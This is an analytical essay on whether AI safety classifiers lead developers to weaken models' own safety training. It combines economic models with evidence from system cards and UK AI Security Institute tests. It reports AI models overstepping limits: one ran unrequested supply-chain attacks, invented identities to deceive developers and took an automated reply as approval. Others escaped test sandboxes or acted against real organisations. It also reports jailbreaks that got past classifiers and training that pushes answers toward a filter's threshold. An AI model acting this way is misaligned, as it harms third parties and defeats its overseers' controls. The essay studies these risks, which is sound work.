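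Moral hazard, the problem Holmström studied, concerns hidden action, whereas adverse selection concerns hidden facts about the people involved. If a developer never cared about safety training and hid this from its customers, that would be adverse selection, since its classifier didn't make it careless.

### An illustrative model of two safeguards

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how crowding out can be harmless in one case and dangerous in another. Let m be the share of dangerous requests that the underlying model fails to decline, and g the share that the classifier misses. If the model and the classifier fail independently, the share that gets past both is g × m.

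The developer would lose L if every dangerous request got through. Safety training costs c/m, so halving the model's failures doubles the cost. The developer chooses m to minimise its expected loss plus its training costs:

L·g·m + c/m

More training reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the harm prevented by a little more training just equals what that training costs, which happens when L·g = c/m². Solving for m gives

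m* = √(c/(L·g))

A better classifier lowers g and therefore raises m*. The developer trains less because each model failure now does less damage.

Let c/L be 0.0001. Without a classifier, g is 1, and the developer trains the model until it fails on 1% of dangerous requests. If the developer then adds a classifier that misses 1% of dangerous requests and leaves the training unchanged, only 0.01% get through. But the developer's best choice is now to train the model only until it fails on 10%, so 0.1% get through.

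| Situation | Model fails on | Classifier misses | Whole system fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 1% | – | 1% |
| Classifier added, training unchanged | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Classifier added, training relaxed | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Training relaxed, classifier worse than believed | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The classifier should have cut the failure rate by 0.99 percentage points, but the rate fell by only 0.9. The developer's response offset the other 0.09 points, an offset ratio of about 9%.

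On a logarithmic scale, the offset ratio is 50%, because the classifier alone would have cut failures by a factor of 100, or two factors of ten, and relaxed training reversed one of them. In this model, the logarithmic ratio is 50% for any classifier whose miss rate the developer knows, because the system's failure rate is √(c·g/L). The ordinary scale is better for estimating how many people a classifier saves, while the logarithmic scale shows how much safer the system could have been, in this case ten times.

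With these numbers, relaxing the training is efficient substitution as well as crowding out. The developer's combined cost of harm and training falls from 2% of L to 0.2%. If it had kept the old training, the combined cost would have been 1.01% of L, nearly all of it for training. It would have spent about ten dollars on the extra training for every extra dollar of harm prevented.

The result changes if the developer overestimates the classifier. Suppose the developer believes the classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests, but it misses 20%. The developer still lets the model fail on 10%, so 2% of dangerous requests get through, twice as many as with no classifier. With unchanged training, the classifier would have cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.2%, a reduction of 0.8 points. The relaxed training adds 1.8 points, so the offset ratio is 225%. On the logarithmic scale it is about 143%.

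After the developer relaxes the training, the system is worse than before only if the classifier's true miss rate exceeds 10%, ten times what the developer believed. A developer that tested its classifier against last year's attacks could be wrong by that much.

Requests can also bypass the classifier, for example when someone runs stolen weights. With the relaxed training, the classifier's benefit disappears if about 9% of dangerous requests bypass it, even if it misses only 1% of the rest. The threshold would be lower if the people who steal weights are also those most able to do serious damage.

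### Overlapping failures and other people's losses

The failure rates above are correct only if the classifier and the model fail independently, without the common-mode failures that Sagan described. Independence is hard to achieve because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues, AI components with a common origin share blind spots. Anthropic, for example, fine-tuned one stage of its newer classifier from a small model in the same Claude family as the model the classifier protects. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes Knight and Leveson's finding that even separately written versions of a program can't be assumed to fail independently.

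Suppose the model fails on 10% of dangerous requests, the classifier misses 1%, and the model also fails on half of those the classifier misses. Then 0.5% get through, five times as many as if the failures were independent. If the model fails on every request the classifier misses, 1% get through, the same as before the developer added the classifier. Overlap alone can't make this system worse than it was without the classifier. That can happen only if the classifier misses more than the developer thinks or some requests bypass it.

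A developer that knew about the overlap would relax its training less. Better still, it could train the model to refuse the disguised requests that the classifier tends to miss, and stop training it to refuse plainly worded ones. The model might then do worse in a guardrail-off test that used plain requests, even though the whole system had become safer. It therefore matters which requests the model fails on, as well as how many.

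Losses borne by other people also change the result, because the developer in the model counts only its own loss, L. Suppose the total harm is 100 times L. Before the classifier, the best failure rate for society, after counting the cost of training, would have been 0.1%, but the developer chose 1%. With the classifier in place, the best rate for society is 1%, so the developer should keep its training unchanged. Instead, it relaxes the training until the model's failure rate reaches 10%.

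The public still gains from this classifier, because the whole system's failure rate on dangerous requests has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. However, the rate should be 0.01%, which the developer could have reached at a cost that was small compared with the harm. Anyone who tests only the full system will see a tenfold improvement and probably be pleased with it, but they won't learn that the rate could have been lower still.

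The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this gap in incentives as a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the people harmed are not their customers. The report's example is AI-generated intimate imagery, where victims suffer harm that the product's price doesn't reflect.

Holmström found that if effort is hidden and the participants simply divide what they produce, generally no division gets everyone to make the best effort. The usual remedies are monitoring and penalties. A guardrail-off test is a kind of monitoring because it lets outsiders see part of the developer's effort that is not visible in the full system's score.

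### How extra safety could make a catastrophe more likely

In the two-safeguard model the developer always releases the same product and changes only its training. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks at the opposite case. Outsiders set the level of safety, S, and the developer chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes a catastrophe or doesn't, and the chance of survival is

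P = e^(−C/S)

The chance that everyone survives is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability C and rises with safety S. The developer's payoff is C + k if everyone survives and 0 if they don't, where k is how much better the developer considers life without AI than the catastrophe. Its expected payoff is therefore e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

One more unit of capability raises the payoff from surviving by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer does best when the two are equal, which gives

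C = S − k

If S is less than k, the developer deploys nothing dangerous and survival is certain. When k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is e^(−1/2), or 61%. If outsiders double the safety level to S = 4, the developer triples its capability to C = 3, and the chance of survival falls to e^(−3/4), or 47%. If it had stayed at C = 1, the chance would have risen to 78%. The offset ratio for the risk of catastrophe is about 178%.

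In the two-safeguard model, a developer ended up with a more dangerous system only if it was wrong about its classifier. Trammell's developer judges the risk correctly and still accepts a greater chance of disaster in return for much more capability, which raises its expected payoff from 1.21 to 1.89. If it instead believed the system was twice as safe as it is, it would choose C = 7 when S = 4, and the chance of survival would be 17%.

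Trammell compares safety work to a fall in the price of capability. When S doubles, the developer can double capability and keep the same chance of survival. If k is 0, it does exactly that, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, the developer more than doubles capability, so its chance of survival falls.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that more capability is always worth more to the developer. Suppose instead that the developer gains nothing beyond C = 3. Raising S from 4 to 8 then leaves capability unchanged and increases the chance of survival from 47% to 69%. In this case, safety work lowers the chance of survival at first and raises it later. Trammell thinks aviation followed a similar path. Hardly anyone would have flown in aeroplanes as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early improvements led to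 more crashes by getting more people to fly. Later improvements made each flight much safer.

A strong objection is that developers may not be holding back at all. A company that already releases everything it can build, as widely as it can, cannot speed up its releases when someone makes its models safer, so all of the extra safety would reduce risk. Trammell largely accepted this about the AI systems of 2024, which he considered neither very capable nor very dangerous, but he expected restraint, and therefore compensation, to increase as the systems improved. Developers now hold back some capabilities, as OpenAI does with Astra's most powerful cyber tools, and a better guardrail could persuade a developer to release capabilities like these.

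Trammell thinks risk compensation is usually partial, because people often have little to gain from taking more risk and take time to respond even when they would gain. He doesn't claim to know how large the effect is for AI.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, reach the more drastic conclusion that safety measures may make the first serious AI failure worse by postponing it until the systems are more powerful. They compare this to giving chalk to a rock climber who is four feet off the ground and certain to fall. The chalk will help her climb higher, so her fall will be worse.

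Cappelen and colleagues' argument depends on three assumptions: a serious failure will happen eventually, a failure will probably do more damage the more powerful the AI is, and safety measures raise the level of power at which the first failure occurs. The first is the easiest to reject. If a guardrail can prevent a disaster permanently, or until someone builds a better one, a serious failure may never happen. They reply that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, but this doesn't show that a serious failure is certain.

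Other critics could accept that failure will come and try to limit the damage, or argue that the benefits of AI and the lessons of early failures outweigh it. The paper raises difficulties for these replies too, though it presents the whole argument as a puzzle about which assumption to give up. The argument applies much better to a classifier that leads a developer to build a more powerful model than to one that protects a model the developer was going to release anyway. The paper makes a similar exception for sterilising surgical instruments, which doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

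### When one company counts on another

The discussion so far has been about a single developer who makes all the decisions. But often one company trains a model and another builds a product with it and adds its own filters, so each can leave some of the safety work to the other. Varian (2004) studied this problem for computer systems whose reliability depends on several people, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*.

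Varian distinguishes three ways the parties' efforts can combine. Reliability may depend on the total effort, like a city wall whose strength comes from all its builders' work. It may depend on the least effort anyone makes, if attackers can pick the lowest part of the wall. Or it may depend on the greatest effort, if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

A trained model with a classifier around it is closest to the total-effort case if the two fail independently. Each safeguard divides the number of successful attacks by some factor, and on a logarithmic scale those factors add up. The least-effort case applies if attackers can choose between the protected service and a stolen copy of the weights. They will pick whichever is easier to attack, and a better classifier won't help if the stolen copy is easier.

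When the outcome depends on total effort and everyone decides at the same time how much to contribute, only the person with the most to gain relative to their costs does any work, and everyone else relies on them. The total is always less than would be best for the group, because that person ignores the benefit to the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for the most advanced AI, likewise predicts that companies will spend far less on security than they should if they invest separately and each one's security depends on the others'.

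The outcome can be worse when the companies act in turn. Suppose a failure would cost the model's developer 40 and its deployer 10. Each unit of effort costs 1, and the chance of failure is e^(−x), where x is their combined effort. If they decided at the same time, the developer would do all the work and reduce the chance of failure to 2.5%. But the developer moves first, and it knows the deployer will add filters if the model arrives unprotected. Those filters would reduce the chance of failure to 10%, leaving the developer with an expected loss of 4. Doing the work itself would cost the developer about 4.7, counting both effort and the remaining risk. It therefore does nothing, and the system fails four times as often as it would if they had decided at the same time.

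Varian recommends that the party with less to gain relative to its costs go first. This is difficult with AI models because someone has to train a model before anyone can deploy it.

Regulation can add to the problem. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a game between a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular field, such as medicine. The developer brings the model to a safety level b₀. The specialist then raises it to b₁, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. In the simplest version, with a share d of the revenue going to the developer, their profits are

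Developer: d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

Specialist: (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ are the cost parameters. Each party's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so splitting the work costs less than leaving it all to one party.

Suppose the developer and the specialist share the revenue equally, r is 2 and both cost parameters are 1. Without regulation, the developer provides half a unit of safety and the specialist adds another half. The final safety level is 1, and each makes a profit of 0.75.

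Now a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of at least 0.95, which is lower than the level it already had. The developer can then provide no safety at all, knowing that the specialist has to reach 0.95 without help. The specialist's revenue is 0.95 and its costs are about 0.90, so it stays in business with a profit of just under 0.05. The developer's profit rises to 0.95. Final safety falls from 1 to 0.95, and the specialist pays for all the safety that remains.

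With these numbers, any minimum between 0.75 and 1 reduces safety to that minimum. A minimum below 0.75 changes nothing, because cutting safety that far would lose the developer more revenue than it saved. The worst minimum is therefore just above 0.75, which reduces safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum reduces safety however the two parties divide the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

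In the revised version of their paper, Laufer and colleagues compare the developer's contribution to a base camp from which specialists climb further. If the developer knows that the law will make the specialists reach a certain height anyway, it can set up the camp lower down. Similarly, a rule that companies using a model must filter its answers could lead the developer to do less safety training, particularly if the rule requires less than those companies were already achieving.

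Minimum standards for both parties can solve this. In the same example, suppose the developer has to reach 0.6 and the final product 1.2. The developer provides 0.6 and the specialist adds the other 0.6, so safety rises by a fifth and each party's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.84. Both would have liked this arrangement before regulation, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

A more recent model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) doesn't produce the backfiring effect. It has one provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the provider's chatbot. The firms lose reputation when the chatbot makes mistakes, and the provider can charge more for access to a safer one. In this model, a weak minimum standard for the firms has no effect, and a stricter one never leads the provider to invest less in safety.

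Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier game's simplified costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. So a weak rule could backfire, but we shouldn't assume that every one will. Tsoy's results also cover only ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, and not catastrophic risks, which are a large part of why developers of the most capable models build classifiers.

Tsoy's model still has a lot of crowding out. Suppose each firm wants safety work worth 100 units in total. If the provider's work is worth 30 units to a firm, the firm does 70 itself. If the provider's contribution rises to 60, the firm cuts its own to 40, so the total stays at 100. The total rises only when the provider contributes more than 100, and by then the firms are doing nothing. Replacing their work could still be efficient if the provider can do it more cheaply for everyone at once, but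 the provider may do too little because its fees don't capture the full benefit to the firms.

### The case for safety outside the model

Moving effort away from safety training might be right even if it saves no money. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2024 AI Snake Oil article *AI safety is not a model property* that a model usually lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse.

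The main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To be sure of not helping with phishing, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Biology raises a similar problem, because most of the questions someone would ask while making a weapon are also ordinary questions about biotechnology.

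Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model. Email scanners can check links and attachments regardless of who wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can review an account after hundreds of requests and learn much more about the customer's intentions than it could from a single request. If they are right, some refusal training prevents little misuse and causes a lot of over-refusal, and a developer could relax that part with little loss of safety.

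This argument supports classifiers less than it might seem to. An input classifier receives the same request as the model and usually has no more information about who sent it or why. Like the model, it can't tell a marketing email from a phishing email. The AI Snake Oil essay makes a much stronger case for monitoring accounts and protecting the places where attacks happen than for classifiers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce it. A reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that the best place for a safeguard depends on the case, and that general rules for or against working on the model are unhelpful. That seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions support it. Two years later, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026)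 argued, much like Narayanan and Kapoor, that developers should consider the safety of models as parts of larger systems, where some controls may be outside the model.

Moving safety outside the model can also create moral hazard if it shifts the burden to other people. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that downstream defences place a heavy burden on the rest of society. Everyone has to learn to doubt realistic videos, for example, while the developer keeps the revenue from the model that can make them. They think developers should morally bear some of this burden but see no legal way to make them do so.

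One proposal would require companies that host models to monitor and report misuse. It cites the principle of the least-cost avoider, the legal idea that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should be responsible for it. Varian's analysis supports the principle when total effort determines reliability. In that case, the right amount of effort results from fining the party that can prevent failures most cheaply an amount equal to everyone else's losses.

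When reliability depends on whichever party makes the least effort, Varian finds that making one party pay for every failure generally doesn't work. The law has to set a standard of care and hold liable whoever falls below it. This applies to a developer whose model can do serious damage if someone steals its weights, so its safety training would have to meet its own standard however good the classifier was.

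## Does a classifier lead to weaker safety training?

The argument that classifiers do harm by weakening safety training has five premises:

1. Safety training is costly.
2. A classifier makes further safety training less valuable.
3. Developers respond by doing less of it.
4. The underlying model becomes less safe as a result.
5. This does harm where the classifier fails or is absent.

The argument needs all five claims to be true. The earlier two-safeguard calculation assumed the first three, so it isn't evidence for them. Developers publish a fair amount about how their models behave with guardrails off but very little about what they spent on safety training or why, so it is hard to tell whether a classifier changed anyone's decisions.

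### What safety training costs

Computing is probably a small part of the cost of safety training. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters on a single graphics processor by adjusting about 1% of the parameters. The most capable models are much larger, but a round of safety fine-tuning still takes little computing compared with the original training.

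Over-refusal also seems to be a smaller problem than it used to be, at least in clear cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5, which is available to the public, and Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards and is available to a small number of vetted partners. Without its deployment safeguards, Mythos 5 declined only 0.03% of requests that touched on a sensitive subject but were appropriate to answer. Ambiguous cases are harder. Anthropic says it is difficult to distinguish helping a drug user stay safe from helping him take drugs, and a model trained to be stricter about such requests will sometimes withhold advice that could save a life.

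The larger demand is probably on skilled people and time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies.

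The main drawback of safety training is that the people doing it could be making the model more capable instead. But Anthropic accepted that drawback when it already had extensive classifiers.

### Where a classifier can replace training

A classifier reduces the value of safety training only for the requests it covers. The new classifiers on Fable 5 target requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and efforts to build rival frontier models. They don't target conversations about suicide, illegal drugs or stalking.

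The Fable 5 system card compares the same weights on the same test with Anthropic's classifiers on and off. The test used harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the score was the share of answers that didn't help with the harm. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 scored 97.09% with its safeguards off and Fable 5 scored 96.94% with its classifiers on. The margins of error were about 0.2 points, so the classifiers made no detectable difference. They would therefore give a developer no good reason to relax its training on these requests.

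Cybersecurity is different. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training and gave it up to 400 turns with a target model, letting it backtrack whenever the target blocked it. With their usual safeguards in place, the attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%. It got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. Much of the drop is probably due to the new classifiers, though the models also differ. When the full system already stops 95% of such attempts, extra refusals by the model can improve the result only slightly in a test like this one.

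Selling to specialists is another reason to expect less refusal training in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells the same model to the public and to vetted specialists. It can lift a classifier for a security company that needs to test its own network, but refusals trained into the model's weights would still hinder that company. A developer with such customers therefore has a commercial reason to train fewer refusals into the model and rely on the classifier instead. For those customers, this could be efficient substitution, since the refusals they avoid would have been over-refusals.

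If classifiers crowd out safety training, models should get worse at declining requests about hacking and biological weapons, which the classifiers cover, but change much less on other subjects.

### Claude's refusals from June to September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which also share their weights, came out on September 1. It has results for several recent models on the same test of harmful requests:

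| Model | Harmless answers, no system prompt | Harmless answers, with the claude.ai system prompt | Appropriate requests refused, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Fable 5 on claude.ai) | 97.09% | 99.54% | 0.03% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% |

Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 gave some help on 2.9% of harmful requests, and Fable 5.1 did so on 5.3%. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own app, the share stayed just under 0.5%. Crowding out of safety training would produce this pattern, with a less safe model inside an equally safe product. An effort to reduce over-refusal can't explain much of the change, because Mythos 5 already refused almost no appropriate requests.

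But most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Anthropic's new classifiers don't cover those subjects. Typically, the model declined to give an injection dose and then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades such answers harshly, and many of them discouraged drug use. On claude.ai, the system prompt closed the gap, rather than a classifier.

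Results were mixed in longer conversations, in which a simulated user gradually tries to steer the model towards harm. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 overall but worse on surveillance, violent extremism and biological weapons. The biological weapons result fits the prediction, because Anthropic's classifiers cover that area. Three weeks later, that result was reversed in a model with the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, Opus 5.5, it improved on Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and covert influence campaigns.

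The result that best fits crowding out is also from Opus 5.5. Anthropic tested the model on coding and computer-use tasks without the safeguards used in production. Of the models evaluated, it helped with legitimate security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. Security is the very field where the classifiers intervene most and where vetted customers want a model that readily helps. However, Mythos 5.1 had refused malicious requests about as often as other recent models, so the Opus 5.5 result may not be part of a trend.

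Small declines can also accumulate without anyone treating them as important. Anthropic described Opus 5's handling of harmful requests as comparable to Opus 4.8's, and then described Opus 5.5's score as slightly lower than Opus 5's. Opus 4.8 scored 97.46% in June and Opus 5 scored 96.34% in September, though Anthropic had changed some of the test questions, which may explain part of the difference. Scores have also risen between models. Mythos 5 scored higher than the earlier Mythos Preview, which scored 95.86%, despite the new classifiers around Mythos 5's public version.

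Overall, Claude models became somewhat more likely to help with harmful requests during the summer of 2026, but the changes don't closely match what the classifiers cover. A general shift towards helpfulness would explain the results about as well as classifiers crowding out safety training.

### A system prompt in place of training

The regression in Fable 5's conversations about suicide and self-harm shows how an easy fix outside the model can make it less urgent to fix a problem in training. Mythos 5 responded appropriately throughout in 54% of simulated conversations, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview and 74% for Sonnet 4.6. The margins of error on the first two figures are 14 and 13 points, so chance could explain much of the drop from Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's experts read the conversations and also found the new model slightly weaker. It more often suggested substitutes for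 self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, and it gave people diagnoses they hadn't mentioned.

Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai system prompt before the launch, and Fable 5 scored 96% with the new prompt. The prompt did less to reduce the model's tendency to agree that self-harm is an effective way of coping, and Anthropic left that problem to the training of future models.

By September the training had solved part of the problem. Mythos 5.1 suggested substitutes less often and was more likely to ask people directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. It still sometimes implied that self-harm was a useful way to cope, and Anthropic again added instructions to the system prompt. Without the prompt, it responded appropriately in 60% of conversations, too close to 54% to be a clear improvement.

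The system prompt may have slowed the repair by making it less urgent, or the repair may have been too difficult to finish in three months. Either way, the prompt protects only people who use Anthropic's app. Other companies build products on the model through its API, a programming interface that doesn't include the app's system prompt. Anthropic encourages these companies to add similar safeguards, but any that don't will offer people in distress something much closer to the 60% model.

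### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

Before GPT-6 Astra was released, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested it with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The researchers gave the model a security task in a simulated environment and watched whether it attacked targets outside that task. AISI reported on September 28, 2026, that the model had attacked software without being asked to.

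Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. In such an attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

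The figures count completed attacks, which depend on the model's ability as well as its willingness:

P(completed) = P(attempted) × P(completed, given an attempt)

Suppose Astra and Sol were equally willing to attack, and each attempted an attack in 40% of runs. If Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%, this would produce the results AISI found. Astra could therefore have completed more attacks than Sol without having had worse safety training, although it would have needed better training to complete fewer.

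Astra is far more capable at this kind of work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network in which AISI had not planted any route for an attacker. The models had instructions to break in, so the test measured ability rather than willingness. Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time. A fault in the network's router gave both models the same unintended advantage.

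Ability may not be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra carried out various unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, and some of these, such as creating a fake identity, don't require much skill. However, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

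The models may also have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation. AISI regards this possibility as the main limitation of its results. A model that thinks its targets are simulated might attack more freely than it would on the real internet.

AISI's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's simulations of the Hugging Face break-in, in which Sol often targeted off-limits systems and Astra never did. Both results could be right if training fixed behavior in the kind of situation that had already caused trouble but did less for situations the developers hadn't thought of. On September 9 OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

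AISI's test is good evidence that the underlying model can behave dangerously when its classifiers are off. But it is poor evidence that the classifiers led OpenAI to train Astra less carefully, because to judge that we'd need some idea of how OpenAI would have trained it without them.

### Models that improved behind stronger guardrails

Some developers have strengthened the underlying model and the classifiers at the same time. Astra refused far more of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests than Sol did, even though OpenAI had also built stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI also reports that Astra responds more safely when someone asks it to help plan a violent attack or commit fraud while it is working as an agent. OpenAI may have let its classifiers take the place of safety training in some areas, but it didn't do so in all of them.

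Anthropic's later models broke out of a test sandbox less often with each release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed computing environment they weren't supposed to leave. Most of the roughly 1,800 tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%.

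Over the same period, Anthropic's classifiers became less intrusive, blocking about 55% fewer requests on Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If the classifiers had crowded out safety training, we would have expected the model to behave worse and the classifiers to block more.

However, the improvement is in staying within limits, and a model could get much better at that while getting worse at refusing a criminal's request. The 5.2 models also expressed, more often than any other recent Claude models, a suspicion that they were being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the fall from 39% to 3.1% probably overstates the change.

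Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work is further evidence against a simple version of the argument, since the company was expanding its safety work as a whole. But the transfers covered alignment, security, monitoring and external safeguards. Total spending on safety could rise while spending on refusal training fell as a share of the total, or even in absolute terms.

Public incidents may explain why developers improved some behaviour more than others. In July 2026 both companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations during tests, which gave them a strong reason to train models to stay within limits. No comparable incident has drawn attention to models that answer slightly too many questions about drugs.

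### Training a model alongside its filter

The evidence so far concerns whether developers neglect the underlying model. They might instead keep training it, but in a way that suits the classifier. Ball and Haupt argue that this can go wrong if the developer simply teaches the model to avoid being blocked.

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that each answer is harmful and blocks any that score 0.5 or more. The developer rewards the model for helpful answers and penalises it for blocked ones. The model then earns the most reward on a dangerous request by giving the most helpful answer that still gets through, which might score 0.49. It gets no extra reward for a more cautious answer that scores 0.05. Training therefore pushes answers towards the 0.5 threshold, where classifiers tend to make the most mistakes, so more harmful answers get through and more harmless ones get blocked.

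Ball and Haupt express this with a simple formula. Let t be the probability that an answer is harmful, u its benefit to the user, and λ the cost of blocking a harmless answer. If the harm from showing a harmful answer is 1, the expected value of an answer is

Shown: u − t

Blocked: −λ(1 − t)

With u and λ both equal to 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the answers just above the threshold are the worst for the system as a whole. An answer that is almost certainly harmless (t = 0.05) is worth 0.95. At t = 0.45 the value falls to 0.55, because the user sees an answer that may well be harmful. At t = 0.55 the value is −0.45, because the classifier blocks an answer that may well be harmless. At t = 0.95 the value rises to −0.05, because blocking is almost certainly right.

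Ball and Haupt argued that this drift towards the boundary would occur but didn't measure it. None of their experiments trained a model only to avoid the filter, so they don't show how far such training would move its answers. The distance would also depend on the reward. A penalty that kept shrinking as t fell to 0 would favor answers well on the safe side of the boundary.

The researchers did test a remedy, which they call Boundary Guidance. They rewarded models for helpful answers that were far from the filter's boundary on either side. They trained four small open models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks and most of the rest ordinary requests. The filter was Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta published in 2024 for developers to put around language models. GPT-4.1 scored answers to 1,000 new prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 3, and for helpfulness, from 1 to 4. The filter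 was running in all of these tests.

They also tried two variations. One dropped the reward for helpfulness and used only the filter's score. The other taught the model to rely on the filter. Whenever the filter judged a request dangerous, they rewarded the model for a more blatantly harmful answer, on the theory that the filter would catch such an answer more easily.

| Model | Harmfulness before training | After Boundary Guidance | Filter's score only | Relying on the filter |
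|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Boundary Guidance reduced harmfulness in all four models. Helpfulness hardly changed, except in the smallest model, where it rose from 2.13 to 2.26. Using only the filter's score worked about as well for the three larger models, but the smallest learned to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness fell to 1.40.

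Teaching the models to rely on the filter made three of the four systems more harmful. With the largest model, the filter blocked 305 answers, up from 33, but harmfulness almost doubled because the model no longer tended to refuse and the filter missed some harmful answers. Helpfulness also fell in all four models.

This is the clearest experimental evidence that giving up a model's refusals because a filter exists can make the whole system worse. But it's an extreme case, because Ball and Haupt actively trained refusal away, whereas a developer under pressure would more likely just do less to improve it. Their models were also small, and newer classifiers may miss much less than Llama Guard 2 did. With a classifier that catches nearly everything, giving up refusals might not have made the system much worse.

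Even for the successful version, Ball and Haupt scored the models only with the filter on, so a test without it could show that some of them had become more dangerous. There is some reason to check, because the reward formula, as printed, gives a flagrantly harmful answer up to one point more than an equally helpful harmless one. The separate score for helpfulness may have prevented the models from exploiting this, but confirming that would require a test without the filter.

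### Where the underlying model is on its own

Weaker safety training matters most to people who encounter the model without its guardrails. They are easiest to find in tests run with the guardrails off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times on July 28, 2026. The models included versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that aren't on sale. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

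Vetted customers also use models with some of the classifiers relaxed, and their number is growing. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has expanded its verification programme for security work. Claude Enterprise customers outside the programme can also use Mythos 5.2, but only through a product that scans their code for weaknesses. Having trustworthy customers removes most of the risk of deliberate misuse, but it doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions.

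Where the classifier is running, attackers can sometimes get past it. AISI's testers took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking, and about two more days to get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. By launch, they hadn't got it to complete a long attack. If an attacker does get past the classifier, a model that itself refuses harmful requests could still stop them.

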